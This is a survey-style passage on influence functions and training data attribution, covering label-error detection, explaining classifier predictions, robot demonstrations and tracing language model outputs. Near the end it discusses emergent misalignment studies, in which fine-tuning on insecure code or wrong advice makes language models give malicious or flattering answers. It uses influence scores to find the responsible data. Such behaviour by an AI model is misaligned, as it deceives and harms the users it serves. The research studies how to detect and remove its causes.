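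Confident learning, implemented in the open-source library Cleanlab, uses cross-validation to get held-out predicted probabilities for every example. From these it estimates how many examples have each combination of assigned and true label, such as how many birds are labelled "dog". For each combination where the two labels differ, it flags the estimated number of examples, starting with those whose assigned label is least plausible given the predicted probabilities. Unlike influence scores, which only rank examples, confident learning also estimates how many labels are wrong.

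### Random flips and real annotation errors

A random flip can turn a truck into a frog, and almost any method notices that. People make different mistakes. They confuse classes that look alike, such as crocodiles and alligators, and they disagree about blurred or ambiguous pictures. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, compared TracIn with several rivals on four kinds of error:

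- uniform flips to any other class
- class-dependent flips, where all the changed labels in one class move to the same other class
- confusable flips, where the new label is the wrong class that a trained model finds most likely
- human errors, from sets in which one annotator labelled each image

Srikanth and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. All the methods started from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For TracIn, they computed self-influence from the last layer at five checkpoints. For confident learning, they used ten rounds of cross-validation with full fine-tuning. They also built a simpler detector, SEMD, which fits a logistic regression to CLIP's features and applies confident learning to its predictions. The method that needs the least compute involves no training and flags any image whose assigned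 label differs from CLIP's closest matching class.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. F1 depends heavily on how common label errors are, so the last column gives the score for flagging every example.

| Errors | Share wrong | TracIn | Confident learning | SEMD | CLIP without training | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
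| CIFAR-10, uniform | 60% | 0.970 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 30% | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.876 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, confusable | 10% | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.630 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, human | 17% | 0.914 | 0.881 | 0.866 | 0.770 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 60% | 0.908 | 0.732 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent | 30% | 0.715 | 0.753 | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.46 |
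| CIFAR-100, confusable | 10% | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.328 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 40% | 0.774 | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.779 | 0.57 |

TracIn had the highest score in four of the eight rows and beat confident learning in six. It lost to confident learning only on class-dependent flips, where errors repeat and self-influence should be weakest. On CIFAR-100 with these flips, SEMD beat TracIn by a wide margin. With 60% uniform flips, full confident learning was barely better than flagging everything, possibly because the fine-tuned networks had overfitted the wrong labels.

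TracIn's advantage over the faster methods is small, however. It took 10 hours on one GPU, while SEMD took 2 and CLIP without training took 0.1. For human errors on CIFAR-100, CLIP without training scored best. TracIn's results also relied on information that a user might not have. Srikanth and colleagues took its cutoff from confident learning, which ran for 40 hours, and found that TracIn's results depend strongly on the cutoff. They also used clean validation labels to decide when to stop training, so self-influence still relied on some clean data.

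On human errors, validation-set scores have done far worse than self-influence. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, trained a ResNet-34 from scratch on human-labelled versions of the same images, called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. CIFAR-10N has several versions. One uses the annotators' majority label, another a single annotator's label, and a "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever any annotator gave one. With 10,000 clean validation images, the AUCs were:

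| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, one annotator | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| LiSSA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EK-FAC | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| EK-FAC, best checkpoint | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Scores from the fully trained model were often little better than guessing at finding mislabelled examples. EK-FAC did better at an earlier checkpoint, which fits the explanation that the model has memorised the wrong labels by the end of training. However, choosing the best checkpoint requires knowing which labels are wrong. A better approximation of the Hessian also helped, but far too little to make the scores reliable.

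Ye and colleagues first tune the trained model on the clean validation images for 1,000 steps using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters where the loss stays low after any small change to them. Then they score each training example by ∇L(z)ᵀ D⁻¹ ∇L(z), where D holds each parameter's average squared gradient on the validation images, and treat examples with high scores as possibly mislabelled.

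Their own tests suggest that the flatness of the minimum, which they credit for the improvement, contributes little. Ordinary tuning without the search for a flat minimum already gave an AUC of 0.959 on the worst version of CIFAR-10N, compared with 0.965 for the full method. The form of the score matters far more. The same tuning with the standard signed formula gave an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Tuning on the validation set pushes the average gradient over that set towards zero, so the signed scores nearly vanish.

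The formula that works uses the training example's gradient twice and no validation gradient, so it is a form of self-influence. Unlike the usual form, it uses a model tuned on clean data and curvature computed from clean data. A model tuned on 10,000 correctly labelled images should also have a high loss on wrong labels, so sorting examples by loss would be a simpler way to find them. Ye and colleagues compared their method only with other influence methods, so it is unknown whether it works better than sorting by loss. A smaller clean set would still be useful, since using 1,000 validation images instead of 10,000 reduced the AUC on the worst version only from 0.965 to 0.937.

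TracIn's results in the two studies seem to conflict. On CIFAR-10 images labelled by one annotator, Srikanth and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.914 using self-influence on a pre-trained model with early stopping. Ye and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.62 using signed validation scores on a network trained from scratch for 100 passes through the data. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the cancellation of signed scores and the memorisation of labels would both tend to lower the second score. For someone without time to compare many settings, self-influence on a pre-trained model with early stopping is the safer starting point.

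Both studies also treat the original CIFAR labels as correct, although some contain human errors. A detector that finds one of these errors is therefore counted as raising a false alarm. Pleiss and colleagues' method flagged 13% of the original CIFAR-100 training set, and removing those images lowered the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%, so at least some of them were probably harmful.

### How many flagged labels are really wrong

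Most of these tests spoil between 10% and 60% of the labels. A carefully made dataset may have far fewer errors, and the same detector then produces a much worse list. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the wrong labels and also flags 5% of the correct ones. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the results depend on how many labels are wrong:

| | 10% of labels wrong | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
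| Wrong labels | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Correct labels flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when fewer examples are mislabelled, most of the examples it flags are correctly labelled, because it wrongly flags 5% of the correct labels and there are so many of them. To reach a precision of 67% in the second column, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.45%.

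AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common errors are. Ye and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.96 on both the majority and the worst versions of CIFAR-10N. They also report average precision, which is the mean of the precision measured at each wrong label in the ranked list. It was 0.95 on the worst version but 0.80 on the majority version, which has fewer errors.

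A precision of 15% is good enough if a person reviews the flagged examples. Checking all 585 finds 90 errors, while checking 585 random examples would find about 6. Deleting all 585 without review would remove more than five correct examples for every mislabelled one. Correct examples with high self-influence also tend to be unusual, so deleting them would remove information that the model can't easily learn from the rest of the data.

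Checking a small random sample of labels by hand before starting gives an estimate of the error rate, and so of the precision to expect. Results on real datasets follow the same pattern. Pleiss and colleagues' method flagged 17.8% of about 100,000 images that other researchers had collected from web searches without checking the labels. Deleting the flagged images reduced the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, which human annotators had labelled carefully, the method flagged 2.7% of the images. Deleting those hardly changed the test error, which went from 24.2% to 24.4%.

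## Explaining a classifier's prediction by its training examples

Influence functions can rank training examples by how much they helped or harmed a single prediction. A saliency map instead highlights the pixels or words that the prediction is most sensitive to. Suppose a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf. A saliency map might highlight the snow in the background, while the most influential training examples might include photos of wolves in snow, which would suggest why the snow affected the prediction.

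### Reading a list of helpful and harmful examples

The training examples behind an error, such as the wolves in snow, are at the bottom of the list if the scores measure the loss on the query's true label, and at the top if they measure the loss on the label the model predicted.

An example that harms one prediction can still be good training data. A correctly labelled wolf in snow harms the prediction for this husky but may help with many other pictures. The prediction depends heavily on the top few examples if their scores are many times larger than the rest. If the scores decline gradually over thousands of examples, the top five explain only a small part of the prediction.

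Koh and Liang used such lists to compare two classifiers that gave the same correct answer. Both learned to tell dogs from fish using 900 training images of each. One was the Inception network with only its top layer trained. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares images by the distance between their pixel values.

When the support vector machine classified a test picture of a fish, training images with very different pixels had almost no influence. Among images with similar pixels, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly harmed it. In the Inception network, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Koh and Liang took its two most helpful training images as a sign that it had learned the distinctive features of clownfish. They judged this by eye from a single test picture, so it is better evidence that the two models differ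 than of what either one learned.

Some of the images that most helped the Inception network recognise the fish were of dogs. This can happen in any linear classifier. Training on a dog image lowers the "fish" score of images whose features resemble the dog's, but raises it for images whose features point the opposite way. A helpful example can therefore come from another class and look nothing like the image being classified.

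### Tracing errors to four patients

Koh and Liang's second case was a logistic regression that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 127 features of about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who were not readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The retrained model then misclassified many children in the test set.

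Influence scores revealed the cause, but inspecting the model's coefficients did not, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen child whom the model misclassified, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who was not readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones. The "child" feature is non-zero only for these four patients, so the other patients barely constrain its coefficient.

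Koh and Liang then differentiated the influence of the four children with respect to each of their input features, and found that the "child" feature accounted for a significant part of it. This combines the two kinds of explanation by identifying both the training examples and the feature that mattered. The case was favourable, however, because the model was convex, the fault was large and artificial, and the query patient was also a child.

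### Language classifiers and accidental patterns

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov applied the method to BERT for deciding whether a film review is positive and for natural language inference, which here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the last four of BERT's twelve layers on 10,000 examples per task. Scoring all the training examples for one query took about ten minutes on a single GPU.

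They first checked the scores by removing a tenth of the training set, chosen in four different ways, and retraining with five random seeds. The average changes in the model's confidence in its original prediction were:

| Examples removed | Film reviews | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most opposed | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
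| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |

Removing supportive examples clearly had the predicted effect. The result for opposing examples is less certain, because the changes were small relative to the variation between runs. The test also removed 1,000 examples at a time, so it is better evidence for the ranking as a whole than for the five or ten examples a person would read.

Influence scores and saliency maps gave compatible results on film reviews but not on language inference. In reviews, training examples that contained the query's most salient word tended to be more influential, which makes sense if single words such as "dull" decide the answer. In language inference, the relation between words matters more, and highlighting words one by one captures little of that relation.

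The lists also hinted that the model might be using a shortcut, judging that one sentence follows from another simply because they share many words. The model correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". But the training examples that most supported this decision had nothing to do with the passive voice. They were all pairs that shared many words, including a sentence paired with an identical copy of itself.

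To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted each training example's influence against the share of words its two sentences had in common, and fitted a quadratic curve. A large positive quadratic coefficient means that word overlap is high among both the most supportive and the most opposing examples. On test sentences designed to have complete overlap, the average coefficient was about 0.0033, whether or not the model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. On ordinary test sentences, it was 0.00065. When Han and colleagues added "not" to the second sentence of the designed pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

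They caution that a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. A model that had learned how the passive voice works might also draw on pairs with many shared words, since active and passive versions of a sentence share them. Someone also has to think of word overlap before they can measure it.

### Why the same outliers keep appearing

The lists of most influential training examples for different queries often begin with the same few examples. A training example that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so changing its weight moves the parameters a long way and affects almost every prediction. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most helpful training images for a logistic regression model's prediction on each of 10,000 test digits. Only 4,984 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists,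 and the model gave those images' own labels an average probability of just 0.27.

Such examples are useful for finding wrong labels, for the same reason that high self-influence is, but less useful for explaining one particular prediction. Barshan and colleagues therefore looked for the example with the largest effect on the query for a given amount of change to the whole model, rather than the one with the largest effect regardless of that change.

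The answer follows from the influence formula. Putting extra weight ε on example z changes the query's loss by about ε∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), ignoring the sign, and moves the parameters a distance of ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. If the parameters may move no further than δ, then ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. The largest possible effect on the query is δ times the size of

RelatIF = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖.

Since δ is the same for every example, ranking by this ratio answers the question. The ratio depends on the direction in which an example moves the parameters but not on how far it moves them. A second version limits the change in the model's losses rather than the change in its parameters and divides by the square root of the example's self-influence.

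With the second version, 30,431 different training digits filled the same 50,000 places, with an average probability of 0.93. The lists also look more sensible. For a network that predicts the language of a surname, the plain influence list for the Russian name "Vasyukov" consisted of Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai". RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov".

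Unlike ordinary influence, the RelatIF score does not estimate what would happen if the example were missing. The four-point line fit has only one parameter, so an example can push it only up or down. RelatIF gives all four points a score of the same size, 0.842, with a plus sign for the correct points and a minus sign for the mislabelled one. These scores no longer show that the mislabelled point has three times the influence of any other. Barshan and colleagues accept that a data scientist with a faulty dataset may want to see both the RelatIF list and the ordinary influence list.

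### Comparison with nearest neighbours

Since RelatIF tends to return examples that resemble the query, a simple search for similar examples might do just as well. Barshan and colleagues tested this on the digit model. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top training image chosen by each method and retrained:

| Method | Rise in the query's loss | Distance the parameters moved | Overall change in training losses |
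|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limiting parameter change | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limiting loss change | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's top training example had about four-fifths as much effect on the query as the example with the highest influence score, and disturbed the rest of the model about a tenth as much. The nearest neighbour had less than half the effect of the example with the highest influence score. The standard errors in the first column are around 0.0025, so the order of the methods is plausible but not certain.

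For a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, RelatIF's lists shared only 3% to 6% of their images with the nearest neighbours, and plain influence lists shared about 1%. However, these neighbours were chosen by straight-line distance between images, which is a poor measure of what a network treats as similar. Neighbours chosen by distance between the network's own features would be a stronger baseline.

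Influence scores are closely related to nearest-neighbour search. When only the last layer of a two-class model is trained, the influence score is a similarity between two feature vectors, adjusted for curvature and scaled by how badly the model fits each example, with a sign that depends on their labels. RelatIF removes the scaling for the training example but keeps the sign. Tailor and colleagues give this as the reason it selects fewer outliers and mislabelled examples. The result is a nearest-neighbour search with a curvature-adjusted measure of similarity.

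A similarity search in feature space needs no Hessian or gradients, so it is a sensible first step for someone who only wants to see comparable cases. But it can't establish that an example caused a prediction, because it would return a close match even if the model had never trained on it.

### Whether the lists help people

The most direct test so far gave a negative result. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Some participants saw influential training images, while others saw a saliency map, a ranking of human-chosen concepts, or only the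 model's predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible irrelevant signals.

Without the warning, none of the explanations, including influential examples, helped people notice that a model was faulty. With it, only the ranking of concepts helped, and only when the signal was visible.

One likely reason is the choice of query. If a model relies on a hospital's tag in X-ray images, the list of influential training images for an image without a tag may look normal. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing influence for an input that contains the suspected signal. In the earlier successes, the researchers already knew what the fault might be and chose such inputs. Koh and Liang chose a misclassified child, and Han and colleagues chose sentences designed to expose word overlap.

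People can also interpret the same list of training examples differently, and the list doesn't show which interpretation is right. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a model that classifies a lion as a non-carnivore, with a training picture of a tiger as the explanation. One person could conclude that the model treats the lion as similar to the tiger. Another could take the tiger as a contrast and conclude that the lion's plain coat caused the error.

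Barshan and colleagues mention two other user studies, both from 2019, by Zhou and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, on how example-based explanations affect users' trust. People can trust a model more without getting better at predicting its mistakes. Barshan and colleagues did not test RelatIF on users, so its advantage for human readers remains a reasonable guess.

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) studied what users needed by interviewing 10 people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment, then surveying 31 model developers. They found that the main potential users were developers rather than people who work with finished models. The developers generally preferred explanations that name groups of training examples over ones that name single examples.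 They also wanted to be able to follow their own hunches while debugging and to get stable results, but influence scores can change with the random seed.

Some tools ask the user to make a specific decision instead of only listing training examples. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER, which looks for suspicious labels in newly arriving data. When it flags one, it also shows the training examples that most support the suspicion. The user can then correct the new label, the old ones or both. Deciding which labels are wrong is a narrower task than explaining why a model made a prediction, and a person can do it by looking at a few examples.

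### Tracing a robot's failures to its demonstrations

Robots that learn by imitation allow a stricter test, because developers can remove the demonstrations that a method identifies as harmful and see whether the robot improves. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot arm in *CUPID*. The arm's policy, the network that chooses its actions, learned from 120 to 160 human demonstrations per task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the work as a way to interpret policies as well as choose data.

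Ordinary influence on a test loss is not enough here. A policy can imitate its demonstrations closely and still drop the object, and at test time nobody supplies the correct action for each moment. CUPID therefore measures influence on the chance of success:

1. Run the trained policy several times and record whether each attempt succeeds (R = 1) or fails (R = −1).
2. For each action in an attempt, estimate how extra weight on each step of a demonstration would change the log-probability of that action.
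3. Add up these effects over all pairs of steps, multiply the total by R, and average over the attempts.

A demonstration gets a high score if it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, or those in failed attempts less likely. The method estimates the influence in step 2 with TRAK. On the real robot, it used 25 attempts.

In one task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and one-third showed it being picked up and placed. The researchers made a hidden change to the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, so CUPID had only failures to use in scoring the demonstrations. After retraining on the demonstrations CUPID selected, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

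In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Horizontal pulls were more common in demonstrations with a white background, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if this made the upper book fall. Removing the demonstrations that CUPID identified as harmful raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, with 25 attempts each. Many of the removed demonstrations showed horizontal pulls against a white background.

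These results are good evidence that the scores identified real causes, because the behaviour changed as predicted when the researchers changed the data. They are weaker evidence that a developer could have understood the fault from the list. Agia and colleagues had built the two strategies and the misleading background into the data, so they already knew what the demonstrations identified by the scores had in common. They leave explaining why demonstrations are influential to future work. Calculating the scores also takes about as much computation as training the policy.

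*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later compared CUPID, which uses influence, with other ways of choosing training data. For each of three tasks, every method picked 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to add to 10 real ones, and the retrained robot made 40 attempts. The average success rate was 73.3% with CUPID, 25.8% with a random choice, and 38.3% with a form of nearest-neighbour search that picked demonstrations similar to successful attempts.

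Zhu and colleagues propose a method that keeps a separate influence score for each attempt, to avoid selecting near-duplicates. It favours demonstrations that support attempts not yet supported by those already chosen. Its average success rate was 85.8%. In simulation, where the researchers could run many more trials, its average advantage over CUPID was only 2.1 percentage points.

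## Tracing a language or image model's output to its training data

Language and image models learn from far more data than most classifiers, and much of it is repetitive. Thousands of documents may state the same fact, so an output can depend on a large part of the training data without depending much on any one document. What counts as a source is also less clear. Someone who asks where a model learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland may want a document that states this or the documents that made the model answer "Warsaw", and searching for one can return quite different results from searching for the other.

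### Searching a corpus of millions of documents

A full search has six steps:

1. Choose a query, such as a sentence that the model wrote.
2. Reduce the corpus, either by taking a random sample or by shortlisting documents that share words with the query.
3. Compute an influence score for each remaining document.
4. Normalise the scores for document length and gradient size.
5. Read the highest-scoring passages and form a hypothesis about what they contributed.
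6. Test the hypothesis by retraining without the passages, or by making the model unlearn them, and measure the output again.

The second step limits what the search can find. A shortlist based on shared words leaves out passages that are in other languages or teach the same method in different words. A random sample avoids this problem but misses most rare documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, sampled 5.68 million documents from a corpus of about 1.26 billion, or 0.45%. If only ten documents in a corpus state some fact, a uniform 0.45% sample has about a 4% chance of including any of them.

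Normalising gradients to length one can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose, ignoring curvature, that the query's gradient is (1, 0), a long paragraph's is (3, 4) and a short fragment's is (1, 0). The inner products with the query are 3 for the paragraph and 1 for the fragment, so removing the paragraph should change the query's loss three times as much. After normalising, the scores are 0.6 for the paragraph and 1 for the fragment, so the fragment ranks first.

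Many studies stop at the fifth step. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier work on pretraining data (the large general corpus a language model first learns from) did not check whether the highest-scoring examples had the property of interest.

### Early findings on facts and reasoning

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters and shortlisted training text by its word overlap with the query. They found that the influential passages for small models mostly shared words with the query, while those for the largest models often shared its theme, sometimes in another language.

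Surprisingly, they also found that influence fell almost to zero when a training passage contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order. This suggests that training on "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would do little to help a model complete "The capital of Poland is". The evidence comes mostly from reading the most influential passages, so the study offers hypotheses about how large models generalise but few tests of them.

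*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) used EK-FAC to compare the documents that influence answers to factual and reasoning questions, in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. For reasoning questions, the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type. These documents often demonstrated a procedure, such as a formula or a piece of code, without containing the answer. This suggests that the models had learned general methods for such problems and weren't just recalling solutions.

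Even for facts, documents supporting the answer appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases, according to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of the results.

Chang and colleagues (2025) compared their method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact in question, even though it uses no information about the model. TrackStar was better at finding the passages that most raised the probability of the correct answer when the model was trained on them for one more step. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues had similarly found that BM25 was better than TracIn at retrieving the facts on which they had fine-tuned a language model.

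### How a passage can matter without stating the fact

A language model's loss on "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" falls whenever the probability of "Warsaw" rises, for whatever reason. Suppose that a partly trained model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 10% after "The capital of Poland is", gives other cities 30% in total, and gives words that are not cities the remaining 60%. Three training passages could then have these effects, which are much larger than real ones:

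| Passage | What the model learns | New probability of "Warsaw" | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw, the capital of Poland" | The fact itself | 20% | 0.69 |
| "The capital of Norway is Oslo" | A city name follows "The capital of", which halves the probability of other words | 17.5% | 0.56 |
| A weather report for Warsaw | "Warsaw" is a common word | 15% | 0.41 |

The sentence about Norway has four-fifths as much influence as the one that states the fact. A corpus also contains far more sentences of the second and third kinds, so they can easily fill the top of a list. Chang and colleagues found both kinds among TrackStar's top results, alongside many passages that stated the fact.

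A document can state a fact clearly and still have little influence on the model, because removing one of a thousand documents that state the same fact changes almost nothing. An ordinary search engine is therefore better for finding a document to cite or check. Influence scores take much more computation, but they are worth it when the aim is to change the model's behaviour or understand what it learned.

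### Training models with and without a property

To test whether influence scores find the right data, a researcher has to know which data the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this in November 2026 by training models of the GPT-2 type on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Their test had four steps:

1. Choose a property, either a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find the training sentences that have it.
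2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Score a sample of about five million training sentences, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring ones have the property.

The third step makes it likely that the model learned the answer from the removed sentences. This is not certain, because the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and each was trained only once.

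The grammatical queries were pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. One pattern concerned words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. With 5.6 billion tokens, the full model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of these pairs, and removing the relevant sentences lowered this by 32 percentage points. For the factual queries, the model had to choose the right answer from a list of candidates, with each query worded three ways.

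They ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table gives the highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten that any of three methods achieved: K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
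| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

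BM25 scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". A word search therefore returns sentences with the right pronoun, and nearly all of these have the pattern. BM25's low scores on facts are partly a result of the test, because when the two sentences differ only in "France" and "Germany", the comparison becomes a search for "France". It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, which is closer to how people would use it.

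K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was the best on facts. Gradient similarity, which doesn't correct for curvature, was consistently the weakest, so the correction helped.

Most of the retrieved sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". About 30% of the relevant sentences retrieved for words that need a negative contained a different word of the same kind, such as "ever" for a query about "anymore". For questions and reflexive pronouns, this share was below 3%, so the scores mostly found sentences that repeated the same word.

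For facts, sentences that name both entities made up only 19% of K-FAC's top ten on the Wikipedia model. Another 66% named only one, such as Paris but not France. Some expressed the same relation for another entity, as in the Norway example. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to scaling every gradient to length one. In a very short text, a single name accounts for most of the gradient's direction.

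The retraining results suggest that many sentences naming only one entity did matter. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two entities occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of these 3,221 facts. They then removed every sentence they could find that named both entities, plus sentences that named just one if that entity was uncommon. The retrained model failed on only 261 of the facts the original had learned, so it still got about 60% of them right. It may have relied on sentences that used unusual names for the entities, which the filter would miss, or on general associations strong enough to pick the right answer from a list.

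Counting only sentences that name both entities therefore probably understates the share of top sentences that affected the answer. The 26% figure is still a fair measure of how often a reader would find the fact stated in those sentences.

The influence results also depended on having an incorrect sentence for comparison. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, ranking training examples by the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the pattern. A model's ordinary output comes without an incorrect version, so a person tracing it may have to write one that differs only in the feature of interest.

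### Asking about a concept instead of a sentence

Many questions about language models concern general behaviour, such as why a model flatters its users. A single flattering reply is a poor query for tracing that behaviour to training data, because the reply's loss depends on every word and so also reflects its topic and phrasing.

Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on fine-tuned models. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, training that may not have converged, and a deeper problem with the definition itself, which starts from changes in the parameters even though a large change in them may hardly affect how a model behaves. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also found standard influence functions ineffective at locating the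 training text behind toxic output, and developed a version that looks for harmful tokens.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in this space along which the activations move when a text shows some trait, such as malice. If a(x) stands for one layer's activations on a test input x, then vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. Extra weight on a training example z changes this strength at the rate

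−∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where both gradients are with respect to the parameters. A large positive value means that training on z strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues also simplify the formula. They replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix and treat training as if it adjusted the activations directly, which leaves only −vᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activations. This expression is large if the model would fit z better by moving its activations along v. The projection difference, a method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, approximates it without gradients. It takes the activations on the answer in the training data, subtracts those on the model's own answer to the same prompt, and measures the difference along v. A simpler method, the vector filter, skips the subtraction and measures only the activations on the training answer along v. But it can give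 a high score to text that the model would have written anyway, from which the model has little to learn.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were sound and half were bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and had another language model grade how malicious or flattering the answers were.

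In the main test, which measured malice in the 7-billion-parameter model, Concept Influence changed the behaviour most on all four datasets. It took about as long as the standard influence function, roughly 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter 57, and in many settings both worked about as well as standard influence functions. These two faster methods are most reliable when the training and test data come from similar domains.

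A concept-based query depends on the direction v representing the intended concept. If a direction meant to represent malice also responds to an aggressive tone, aggressive text will score highly whether or not it made the model malicious. Retraining without that text might not reveal the mistake, because removing it could lower the malice score too.

### Filtering by influence and retraining

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of career advice, all of it wrong. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a set of questions on other subjects. If every piece of advice contributed equally to this, it would not matter which fifth of the advice the researchers removed.

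They compared EK-FAC influence with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without using information about the model being trained. Each row below summarises 12 training runs with different seeds and data orders.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
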